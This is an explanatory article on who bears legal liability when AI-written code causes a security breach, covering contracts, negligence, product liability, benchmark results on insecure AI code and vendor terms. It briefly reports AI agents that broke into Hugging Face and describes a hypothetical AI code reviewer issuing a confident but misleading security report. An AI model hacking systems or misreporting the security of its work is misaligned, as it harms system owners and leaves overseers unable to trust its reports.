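# Who is liable when AI-generated software causes a security breach

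## Who is involved when AI-written code is breached, and what can they be liable for?

Liability for AI-written software concerns who must pay when an attacker uses a security flaw in that software to steal or destroy data. The software is written with coding assistants, AI products that write or change code on request. Some complete a line while a programmer types, and others build a whole application from a description in plain English. Human programmers have always left such flaws, called vulnerabilities, in their work, and lawyers were arguing over faulty software long before coding assistants existed. The new difficulty is that the faulty line was written by a machine, which nobody can sue, and that several companies stand between that machine and the person harmed.

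In the United States and the European Union, who is liable for a breach, and for what, depends on several bodies of law, as well as private contracts and insurance policies. These can require different parties to pay for the same breach.

### The parties

The model developer is the company that trains the AI model behind a coding assistant, and the tool vendor sells the assistant. One company can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an assistant that runs on them. Other tool vendors pay to use another company's model. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the AI-written software into use or on sale, and may be a software company with its own security staff or a shop owner who has never read code. The deployer may have business customers, who run the software in their own work. The last group is the people whose data or property the software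 holds. They have often dealt with only one of these businesses and may never have heard of the others.

The attacker is most clearly at fault, but victims can seldom collect damages from them. Many victims never learn who the attacker was. Even an identified attacker may live abroad or be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. Victims therefore bring claims against the companies involved. A small deployer may also be judgment-proof, which gives victims a reason to pursue the tool vendor and the model developer.

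How far up they can reach is disputed. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, rejected the view that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, except where they also offer the model as a service. The participant added that even ordinary software vendors are hard to hold responsible for theirs. This is one person's opinion about AI systems in general, but the remark about ordinary software has support. Kemper (2025) observes in *When the Vibes Are Off* that liability for software defects has deterred less than some people hoped, and that many companies have escaped it by limiting what they promise.

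### The clinic example

An invented case illustrates these positions. A small firm uses a coding assistant to build a booking app for medical clinics. The clinics subscribe to the app, and their patients use it to book appointments and store personal files, such as photographs and symptom diaries. The assistant writes the login page, the calendar and the database, but omits an access check on the database table that holds the patient records. Nobody notices the omission, and some months later an attacker downloads 40,000 of the records. In a variant, the attacker also deletes the patients' personal files, and no copy survives. The firm is the deployer and the clinics are its business customers. The case is not set in a particular country, so that both American and European law can apply to it.

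An app can run for months in this condition because ordinary use does not reveal the fault. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how this happens in apps built with Lovable, a tool that turns prompts into working applications, when they keep their data in Supabase, a database service. The visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, using a key that anyone can copy from the page's source code. The key is public by design, so only access rules inside the database limit which rows each visitor may read. If a rule is missing or too broad, anyone with the key can read the whole table. In the clinic app, a patient who logs in would still see only her own appointments, because the app's pages request nothing else.

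To find the flaw, someone has to think of querying the database as an outsider would. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a comparison of scripts from three AI platforms, concludes that the users most likely to rely on such tools are also the least likely to recognize a vulnerability. The technology executive Ami Luttwak similarly said in Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) that mistakes are more likely when the people building the apps are not developers.

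Security firms have found real apps in much the same state as the one in the clinic example. Crissy Field, a Hamburg company whose research Cornelißen reports, found Lovable apps that gave database records to visitors who had not logged in, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access found a hospital's app that exposed summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Both companies have a commercial interest in such findings, and exposed records are not proof of theft.

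Tool vendors consistently say that the customer is responsible. Lovable tells users in its documentation to make sure their app meets the security needs of its purpose. A public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists missing or weak access rules in Lovable-built sites, a flaw that let outsiders read and write data. The entry, as reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), notes that Lovable disputes it on the ground that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the rival tool Replit, told Axios that users choose whether their apps are public or private.

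### The routes to payment

A claim in contract rests on a promise. A seller who gives a warranty promises that the product works or meets some standard, and the buyer can claim if it does not. Sellers protect themselves with a warranty disclaimer, which states that they make no such promise, and a liability cap, which limits how much they can owe. They may also grant an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. In the clinic example, the clinics could claim against the firm under their subscription contract, and the firm could try to claim against the tool vendor under the terms it accepted when it signed up. The patients may have a contract only with their clinic.

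Commercial lawyers have worked out the dispute between a software seller and its business customer in the most detail. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a law firm's guide to negotiating such contracts, considers a company that uses AI to write a software module for a customer. The customer will argue that a vulnerability from the AI is no different from a human programmer's error. Sellers answer that AI output is probabilistic, that the customer's own inputs shape it, and that open-ended liability bears no relation to the fee. As a compromise, the firm proposes that each party bear the risks it controls. The seller is liable for a vulnerability that was present in the code as delivered and tested, and the customer bears the risk if it modifies the code without rechecking it or runs it in an untested environment. Under that approach, the booking firm would be liable to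 the clinics, because they changed nothing. This is negotiating advice, though, and Morgan Lewis says that the market has not settled on a single approach.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it does not require a contract. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the loss. In a claim against the booking firm, the parties would argue about what a careful company does before it stores medical records. Such a company might, for instance, log in with an account that should have no rights and see what the database returns. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2026) advise that companies may need to document how they use AI coding tools to show, after a breach, that their security was reasonable. *Vibe coding, Real liability*, a note from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, warns deployers that "AI wrote it" is unlikely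 to be a defence, since courts and regulators generally look at security practices rather than who or what wrote the software.

A supplier can sometimes be liable for negligence to victims it never dealt with. After a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a US judge found that Accenture, Marriott's IT provider, owed its own duty of care to Marriott's customers (IAPP, *Third party liability and product liability for AI systems*). The patients could use that reasoning against the booking firm, which supplies the clinics much as Accenture supplied Marriott. It would help them less against the vendor of the coding assistant, because Accenture worked directly for Marriott, while the vendor may know nothing about the clinics or their patients.

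Strict product liability covers harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. The patients would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. They could use this route only if software counts as a product and the law covers their kind of harm. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, whose rules apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts developed product liability for injuries and broken property. Deleting a patient's photographs resembles breaking property more than copying a medical record does, because copying leaves the original in place.

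Data protection law places duties on those who hold or use personal data, whoever wrote the software. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy statute, may require an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. American states also have breach notification laws. These duties fall first on the clinics and the booking firm, because they handle the records. They mostly don't apply to a tool vendor that never stores patient data, but they may apply to one that also hosts the finished app.

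Regulators and other public authorities can act without waiting for a victim to sue. They can investigate, order a company to change its practices and seek penalties. Penalties usually go to the state, so a victim may get better security from such a case but no compensation.

Insurance moves a loss from the policyholder to the insurer, up to the policy's limits, but it doesn't make anyone liable for the breach. If the deployer has few assets, insurance may be the only money available. McDonald Hopkins cautions that deployers should not assume a cyber policy will cover them automatically, because weak security around an AI-built app can become an issue when the insurer investigates the claim.

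### Flawed code, compromised assistants and attacking agents

People use "AI security breach" for three kinds of event, and liability for AI-written software concerns only one of them. In this kind, which the clinic example illustrates, the assistant works as designed, but the code it writes contains a vulnerability that an outsider later exploits. The legal argument is about the quality of the code and who should have caught the flaw.

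A compromised coding assistant is a separate case from flaws in the code an assistant writes. In late October 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to plant tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, another coding assistant. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Those users could complain about how Cursor guarded its credentials and marketplace, and the quality of any assistant's code would be irrelevant to that complaint.

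An AI agent can also carry out an attack itself. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group sued over OpenAI agents that broke into the technology company Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general has since brought his own case (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In such cases, the claimants do not need to show that a customer was using a defective program.

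Some cases are hard to classify. Kemper describes assistants that repeatedly name a software package that does not exist. An attacker can register a package under that name, fill it with malware and wait for an assistant to include it in someone's program. This is best treated as a flaw in AI-written code, even though an outsider planted the malware, because nobody tampered with the assistant and it selected the package.

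### From suggesting lines to publishing applications

GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used assistant, began as a kind of autocomplete for code. A programmer read each suggestion and accepted or rejected it, so the case for holding the programmer's employer responsible was simple. Coding agents now design a program, write it, select components, test it and fix the errors. Building software entirely through prompts in this way is called *vibe coding*, and people who do it may never look at the code. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists terminals, browsers and cloud environments among the things that agents can now access, and argues that organisations must decide who or what has authority to act. Some tools, such as the Build mode of xAI's assistant Grok, can also publish an app from the same chat in which they wrote it (Popular AI, *Researchers found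 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*, 2026).

If risk should follow control, as Morgan Lewis proposes for contracts, each of these steps strengthens the case against the tool vendor. A vendor whose assistant chose the booking app's database, left out the access rule and put the app online controlled most of what went wrong, far more than one whose assistant only completed a few lines of code. The vendor also controlled the defaults. Researchers told Axios that some tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, whereas a secure default would have kept them private. Vendors can also check for missing access rules, which makes it harder for them to argue that security is the customer's responsibility. Lovable runs a quick scan whenever a user publishes an app, and Cornelißen notes that it looks for this flaw. The deeper scan runs only on request, however, and Lovable does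 not guarantee that its scans will find everything.

The vendors' reply has some merit, because the booking firm knew that its app would hold medical records and let patients use it without testing it properly. How much the firm is to blame for that depends on what can be expected of people without training. Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, is doubtful: "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security." Lotz reports that a California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by saying that the AI acted on its own. The law leaves open which of the companies behind the AI should pay.

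Greater autonomy also makes it harder to establish who failed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI reviewer that produces a confident but misleading security report, which a developer approves without checking. It is then hard to determine who is responsible for a later breach. This is an example of what the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". Suppose the assistant in the clinic example had reviewed its own work and reported that the booking app was ready for patients. The firm would argue that it reasonably relied on a security review, and that the tool vendor should answer for a false one. The patients could reply that a company holding 40,000 medical records should have done its own test of the table.

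## How often does AI-written code contain security flaws, and have they caused breaches?

Whether it was reasonable for the booking firm to trust its coding assistant depends partly on how often assistants make mistakes like the missing access check. In the main 2026 tests, which used tasks chosen because they are easy to get wrong, the best-scoring assistants produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25% to 46% of tasks, depending on the test and on whether the request mentioned security. Those rates do not apply to ordinary software, much of which handles nothing an attacker wants. There is less evidence about breaches than about flaws. In the best-documented incidents, data was exposed, but there is no proof that anyone stole it.

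### Tests on security-sensitive tasks

In an early and much-cited 2021 study, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks built around high-risk weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies. That version of Copilot is long out of date. Newer tests usually check both that the code works and that it is secure, because a program that does nothing gives an attacker nothing to exploit. *BAXBENCH* (2025), for example, has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of an application, and the researchers then attack the finished programs. Kadam reports that the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

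Coding assistants more often add to existing software than start from nothing. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of real open-source projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a vulnerability, which the project later repaired. The researchers removed the feature, described what it should do, and had an assistant write it again. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the old vulnerability had come back.

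The best performer in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 running in a research tool called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One task was a function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The assistant's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. A secure version runs a fake check in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. Otherwise, an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. As in the clinic app, ordinary use would not reveal the problem.

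Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, has since run an extended version of SusVibes on commercial assistants. By the end of May 2026, the top scorer in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was Cursor with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced working, secure code for 24% of tasks. Scores then rose quickly. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Code with the Fable 5.1 model produced working code for 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code for 37.4%. (A post from the same company four days later gives the second figure as 36.9%.) *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even so, more than half of each model's working solutions were vulnerable.

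These scores exclude solutions that Endor Labs confirmed a model had copied or recalled. The projects in SusVibes and their repairs are public, so a model may have seen the correct code during training. Excluding these solutions moved Fable 5.1 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5, because Opus 5 fell from 46.4% to 32.4% while Fable 5.1 fell only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Endor Labs confirmed no such cases for GPT-6 Astra.

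One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved resembles the clinic example. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read an error log that could contain sensitive data, because the route to the log skipped the login check. Compagna describes how the AI assistant read the code that serves such files, noticed that this kind of route bypasses the check, and put the log behind a login. Every other combination of assistant and model on the company's board had failed the task.

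*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how securely assistants write code when nobody mentions security. In the SusVibes tests, both Zhao and colleagues and Endor Labs had given the assistants a general instruction to consider it. Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and made three tasks from each, asking the assistant to write a missing function, a whole file or a larger part of the program. Five of the six models wrote working code for about 90% of the 450 tasks. The most secure model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, were not tested, but their jump on SusVibes suggests that they would do better.

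Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among the six tested. That model also helped write the tests and task descriptions, though it ranked in the middle. The scenarios taken from public vulnerabilities are skewed towards large programs and complicated repairs, which makes the test harder than everyday programming.

| Source and date | Assistant and model | Security mentioned? | Works | Works and is secure |
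|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Compagna, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Compagna, September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | Yes | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 87.6% | 46.2% |

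Veracode, which also sells code-security products, reports a less encouraging trend. The latest edition of its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models and 80 tasks. On average, 56% of the code passed the security check, compared with 55% in the company's first report. GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) adds that larger models and models built for coding were hardly any better than the rest, although models that reason before answering had a small advantage.

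Veracode's figures are not comparable with those in the table. The company tested models without the tools that let an assistant read a project and run its code. The "nearly 100%" success rate that it contrasts with security refers to valid syntax, and code with valid syntax can still do the wrong thing. The best models may also have improved even if the average across many models stayed flat. Kadam ran his own tests on thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more secure code. On balance, the leading assistants seem to be improving, from a low starting point.

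### The flaws that assistants miss

Assistants are much better at avoiding some vulnerabilities than others. Veracode found that models used a safe approach in 83% of tasks involving SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The standard defence against this is the same everywhere. The models passed only 15% of tasks involving cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. To prevent that, the programmer has to trace a user's input to every place where it appears in the program.

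AI assistants are bad at preventing the kind of flaw found in the booking app. Wu and colleagues found that the six models wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, but in only 18% where it was access control (who may see or do what). The rate was below 1% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, though only eight of the 150 vulnerabilities were of this type. The researchers explain that good programmers routinely check the limits of a block of memory, whereas requests often don't specify who may read a record. A person who asks for a booking calendar may not say that patients must not see each other's files. The assistant could still ask, or block all access until the user grants it.

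A model may also write insecure code because that code fits the instructions. In one of the tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had to write a service that reads settings from an uploaded archive. It compiled the program and wrote 33 checks of its own, and the program passed all 14 functional tests. But the program read the settings with a function that also executes instructions hidden in the file, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same function.

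Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and three improved considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its code worked almost as often as before. Two other models gained 15 to 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained only one. Information exposure remained among the weakest categories even with the extra sentence.

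This suggests that several models can write safer code than they do by default. That is awkward for the tool vendors, because they could add the sentence to every request themselves. More specific instructions are less certain to work. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked.

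The security of AI-written code also depends on the existing code it builds on. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two assistants build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, without specifying the security settings. After 33 attacks on the results, they concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework, the ready-made code the application was built on. If a framework blocks an attack by default, the application will usually be safe from it even if the assistant does nothing to prevent it.

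Checking and repairing the code afterwards helps, but repairs can introduce new problems. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, asked four Claude models to write short Python programs and ran two scanners over them. Opus 4.8 did best, with no findings in 54% of its first drafts. When he gave the models the scanners' findings and a second model's review and asked for repairs, the number of findings fell by 29% to 69%, depending on the model. But between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding. Human review is thorough, but it is slow and can be expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions on SusVibes for about $10 each, but that the same run created roughly $7,800 of review work, because a reviewer has to read every solution to find the secure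 ones. His employer, Endor Labs, has a commercial interest in selling an alternative to that work, but the cost is real for a deployer the size of the booking firm.

### Are human programmers any better?

None of these scores shows that AI has made software less secure, because people did not attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. SusVibes cannot provide that comparison because all of its tasks come from features that a human first implemented insecurely, so the original programmers would score zero by design. Asare and colleagues' study has the same limitation. They gave Copilot the starting point of programs in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. According to Kadam, Copilot repeated the vulnerable code more often than it wrote the repaired version, though less consistently than the humans had introduced it. This doesn't show that Copilot writes safer code than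 humans, because the study left out every case in which humans got it right.

In 2022, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Today's assistants would probably do better, but the overconfidence may have persisted, especially among users who cannot read the code.

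A later study that Kadam describes looked at projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, after they adopted the AI coding assistant Cursor. It compared the change in those projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt Cursor (a difference-in-differences design). Development sped up a great deal at first but the gain faded, while the number of warnings from automated code checkers rose and stayed high. This suggests that problems caused by an assistant's shortcuts can outlast the gain in speed. Many such warnings concern untidy code, so they are only indirect evidence about security.

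Test scores can support the patients' argument that the booking firm should have expected flaws and looked for them. But without a good recent baseline for human programmers, the scores are much weaker evidence that a human would have remembered the access rule.

### Flaws in published software

Studies of real code avoid the artificial tasks, but researchers must first identify which code an AI wrote. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 files labelled as AI-generated in public GitHub repositories. According to Surikov's summary of the study, 12.1% of the files contained at least one detectable weakness, and Python files had the highest rates. This is far below the failure rates in the tests, as expected, because most files do nothing especially dangerous. But an application consists of many files, and one serious flaw can be enough for an attacker.

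The 12.1% figure could also be too high or too low. Automated analysis can report weaknesses that no attacker could exploit, and it can miss mistakes that depend on what the software is for, such as the missing access rule in the clinic example. Files labeled as AI-written may also differ from the much larger amount of unlabeled AI-written code.

Researchers at Georgia Tech use a tracker called Vibe Security Radar to trace known vulnerabilities back to AI-written code. It starts with public security advisories and looks for the code change that fixed each flaw. Version-control systems record every change to a program and who made it, so the researchers can use a standard command called *git blame* to trace the repaired lines to the earlier change that introduced the flaw. They then check that change for signs of an AI tool, such as a note naming the assistant as a co-author. Finally, the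 researchers use a language model to assess whether the AI-written change caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated critical or high. One, in MyTube code that the tracker attributes to Claude Code, let a stranger gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a login method that replaces the password. The monthly count of AI-linked vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

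The 78 cases found among the 46,831 advisories that the researchers scanned don't measure the AI share of all vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,000, came with a fix that could be traced. Even among those, the method finds only AI tools that leave a signature. If a programmer copies code from a chatbot and saves it under her own name, the record shows a human author. Private software rarely appears in public advisories, so the booking app would probably never be counted, however many records it leaked.

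The tracker can also overcount flaws caused by AI. A signature shows that an assistant took part in a change, but a person may have edited the code before saving it, and the language model may misidentify the cause of a flaw. The researchers warn of errors and omissions. The rise in early 2026 also doesn't show that assistants were getting worse, because more people were using them, and more use can produce more flaws even if the rate per program is falling.

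This method may still be more useful to a court than any of the test scores. The clinics' lawyers would want to know who or what wrote this particular app's database setup and whether anyone changed it later, rather than how often assistants omit access rules in general. A deployer that keeps those records and its prompts is in a better position to bring a claim against the tool vendor, but the same records could also show that the deployer ignored a warning.

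### Exposed data and proven breaches

In 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, and a colleague examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable and found that 170 had weak access rules that let outsiders reach data such as names, email addresses and secret keys for other services. Lovable had added a security scan, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. Customers had to correct their own apps, and Palmer mentioned no compensation in his disclosure for the people whose data was exposed.

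Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had almost exactly the flaw in the clinic example. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of the code. Researchers at the security company Wiz could read and change the site's data, including private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz. As in the Lovable case, data was exposed but there is no proof that anyone stole it, and Wiz's account does not mention payments to users either.

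Hanqing Zhao of the Vibe Security Radar team says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that "the vulnerabilities we found lead to breaches." SusVibes, from a separate group, cites reports that attackers have already exploited some flaws in AI-written code, including faulty login systems. Veracode cites Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, in which software vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 31%, ahead of stolen passwords. But that figure covers all software, and most of the programs that firms run were written at least partly by people.

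Proven thefts may be scarce partly because they are hard to detect. An attacker who copies a database table with a public key sends the same kind of request as an ordinary visitor, and a small firm may keep no logs that would distinguish the two. The booking firm might learn of the theft only when the records are offered for sale. If a security researcher found the flaw first, the firm might never learn whether anyone else had already copied the records, and the patients would struggle to show that they had lost anything.

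## What do the vendors' contracts promise and exclude?

Even if the booking firm can show that its coding assistant left out the access rule, the terms it accepted when it signed up may limit what it can recover from the vendor. These terms typically let users own the code, make them responsible for checking it, and cap the vendor's liability at a small sum. Business customers may also get an indemnity, but it usually covers copyright claims, not security flaws. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. The main exception is gross negligence, which Delta Air Lines alleges in its roughly $500 million dispute with the security company CrowdStrike.

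### The standard terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine providers of coding assistants. Treude took tools from a survey of 90 such systems and from industry lists, and kept those whose terms were public. Two researchers independently read the documents, sorted the clauses by subject (ownership, liability, use of data and permitted use), and discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

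All nine providers' terms gave the user ownership of the output, or at least whatever rights the provider had in it, and required the user to make sure that it was correct and lawful. The terms differed more in how they divided the cost if something went wrong.

| Provider | Main terms on risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | The user bears the risk of using the service. Anthropic's total liability is at most the fees paid or $100, whichever is greater. |
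| OpenAI | The user must evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate. Enterprise customers get a conditional indemnity. |
| GitHub Copilot | The user must ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. |
| Replit | The user indemnifies Replit for any loss that results from their use of the platform. |
| Cursor | The user indemnifies the vendor for claims over unauthorised use, violations of law or of others' rights, and submitted content. |
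| JetBrains | The user indemnifies JetBrains for claims relating to the user's inputs and outputs. |

Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require the user to protect the vendor, the reverse of what a buyer might expect. If the booking firm had used Replit and the patients sued Replit, Replit could ask the firm to repay its legal costs and any damages. Cursor's clause is narrower, and the parties could dispute whether it covers a missing access rule. Either promise is worth little if the firm can't pay.

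Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the user also bears the risk of "Actions" that an agent takes on its own, which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Treude argues that this arrangement made sense when a person was in charge and the model was a sophisticated autocomplete, but fits poorly when an agent plans and carries out the changes. He adds that providers rarely mention users' duties inside the product, so a developer may see them only when opening an account.

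The study covers standard public terms, but large companies often negotiate their own. For Anthropic, Treude read the consumer terms, not the commercial ones that a business would normally accept. Vendors also revise their terms often. Four of the 14 documents were dated January 2026, the month before he last checked them. The document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which Amazon has since merged into another product, was dated 2023. A deployer would be wise to save a copy of the terms it accepted, because a later version may differ.

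### Copyright claims and security flaws

Vendors offer business customers more protection, mainly against copyright claims. In late 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend paying business customers against copyright suits over their models' output and cover the cost. Such a suit might allege that an assistant had reproduced a programmer's code without permission.

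These promises have conditions. Treude notes that OpenAI withholds its enterprise indemnity from customers who switched off or ignored its filtering, citation or safety features, and excludes beta services. OpenAI has also excluded output that the customer modified or combined with other products. This leaves a significant gap for software because most generated code ends up inside a larger program.

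None of the indemnities that Treude describes would pay for a breach caused by a vulnerability in generated code. A vendor may separately promise to keep data secure, but that promise generally concerns data the vendor holds, such as the customer's prompts and source code. It probably wouldn't cover the patients' records, which were in the booking firm's database.

Vendors have practical reasons for accepting the copyright risk and refusing the security risk. They choose the training data and can block suggestions that match public code, so they control much of the copyright risk. Copyright owners have also mostly sued the vendors, so the vendors must defend their models in court anyway. Security flaws are common by comparison, as the Endor Labs tests showed. The size of the loss also depends on facts the vendor may not know. A missing access rule does no harm in an app that displays a café's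 menu, but could ruin a company that stores medical records.

Security losses can also affect many customers at once. If an assistant makes the same mistake in thousands of apps, an attacker can search for all of those apps with one script, and the vendor could face thousands of claims in the same month. A copyright claim is more likely to concern a particular piece of code, which the customer can rewrite.

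Some technology companies do accept a limited share of the risk of a breach. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects intrusions, reported in 2026 that it generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe intellectual property. It also covers certain costs of a breach, but only for customers of Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike staff run the customer's protection. CrowdStrike has bought insurance to cover that commitment.

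A tool vendor that hosts the finished app and sets its access rules has similar control, so it could offer a similar warranty, at least up to a fixed amount. It would still risk facing many claims at once, and an insurer would have to price that risk.

### Disclaimers and implied warranties

A buyer in the United States can have rights that are not written in the contract. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that nearly every state has adopted, adds two promises, called implied warranties, to many sales. The warranty of merchantability requires goods from a merchant who deals in that kind of product to be fit for their ordinary purpose. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose requires goods to meet the buyer's particular need when the seller has reason to know of that need and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill.

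The fitness warranty would suit the booking firm's case well, because the firm told the assistant that the app was for clinics and relied on it to set up the database. But a court would have to decide whether telling the assistant counts as telling the vendor.

Sellers can exclude both warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must mention it by name and be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to notice it. A disclaimer of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous. Phrases such as "as is" or "with all faults" usually exclude all implied warranties. These rules help explain why Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and prints its warning about risk in capital letters. Treude doubts that capitals help developers understand such clauses, but the legal test is only whether they ought to notice them. Some states restrict these disclaimers in sales to consumers, but those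 restrictions would not help a firm that bought the tool for its business.

Article 2 may not apply to coding assistants, because it governs goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software was a good, and compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. Many courts have taken the same view of packaged programs. They are less inclined to treat software as a good when the customer uses it over the internet, which looks more like a service. A coding assistant is closer to a service, since the firm pays for access and receives code generated at its request.

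A company that provides a service must usually take reasonable care, but does not guarantee the result. Whether the vendor is providing a service would matter most if its disclaimer were badly drafted, because a valid disclaimer leaves the firm with no implied warranty either way.

Vendors cannot disclaim their express promises as easily. If a vendor's website stated that every new app restricts access to its database, the firm could argue that this was a factual promise, and a general disclaimer might not cancel it. A slogan about "secure" apps may be too vague to count as a promise. The firm might also rely on a message from the assistant that the app was ready for patients. The vendor would answer that it had warned users to check such output before trusting it.

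An older case, *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, shows how strictly courts can enforce a software seller's terms. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program in 1993 to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid about $1.95 million lower than Mortenson intended, and Mortenson won the job at that price. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some of the customers who had run into it.

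Timberline's licence, which came with the disks, limited the company's liability to the licence fee. Mortenson argued that it had never agreed to this. In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program, and that the limit was not unconscionable (too unfair to enforce). Both companies accepted that Article 2 covered the software, so the case did not settle whether it covers other programs.

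The booking firm would find it even harder to deny that it had agreed to the terms, because people who sign up online usually have to click to accept them. It might have a better argument that the terms are unfair, since Mortenson was a large contractor buying a professional tool, whereas coding assistants are sold to people who could not judge the risk they are accepting. Still, courts rarely find a limit on liability for financial loss unconscionable when the buyer is a business.

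### When a cap fails

Besides capping their liability, vendors often exclude whole categories of loss, such as lost profits. Courts enforce both kinds of clause in most business disputes, but they may look at how clearly the contract sets them out. MMM Law's *Drafting a Contract with a Limitation of Liability Clause* (2019) describes a Georgia appellate ruling that such clauses are generally but not always enforceable, and lists ways to make sure the parties see and understand them.

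Many states also do not let a company limit its liability for gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Georgia's statute defines it as failing to take even the care that every person of common sense would take, however inattentive. Delta hopes to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The case involves the same kind of contract terms, though it concerns a crash rather than a breach.

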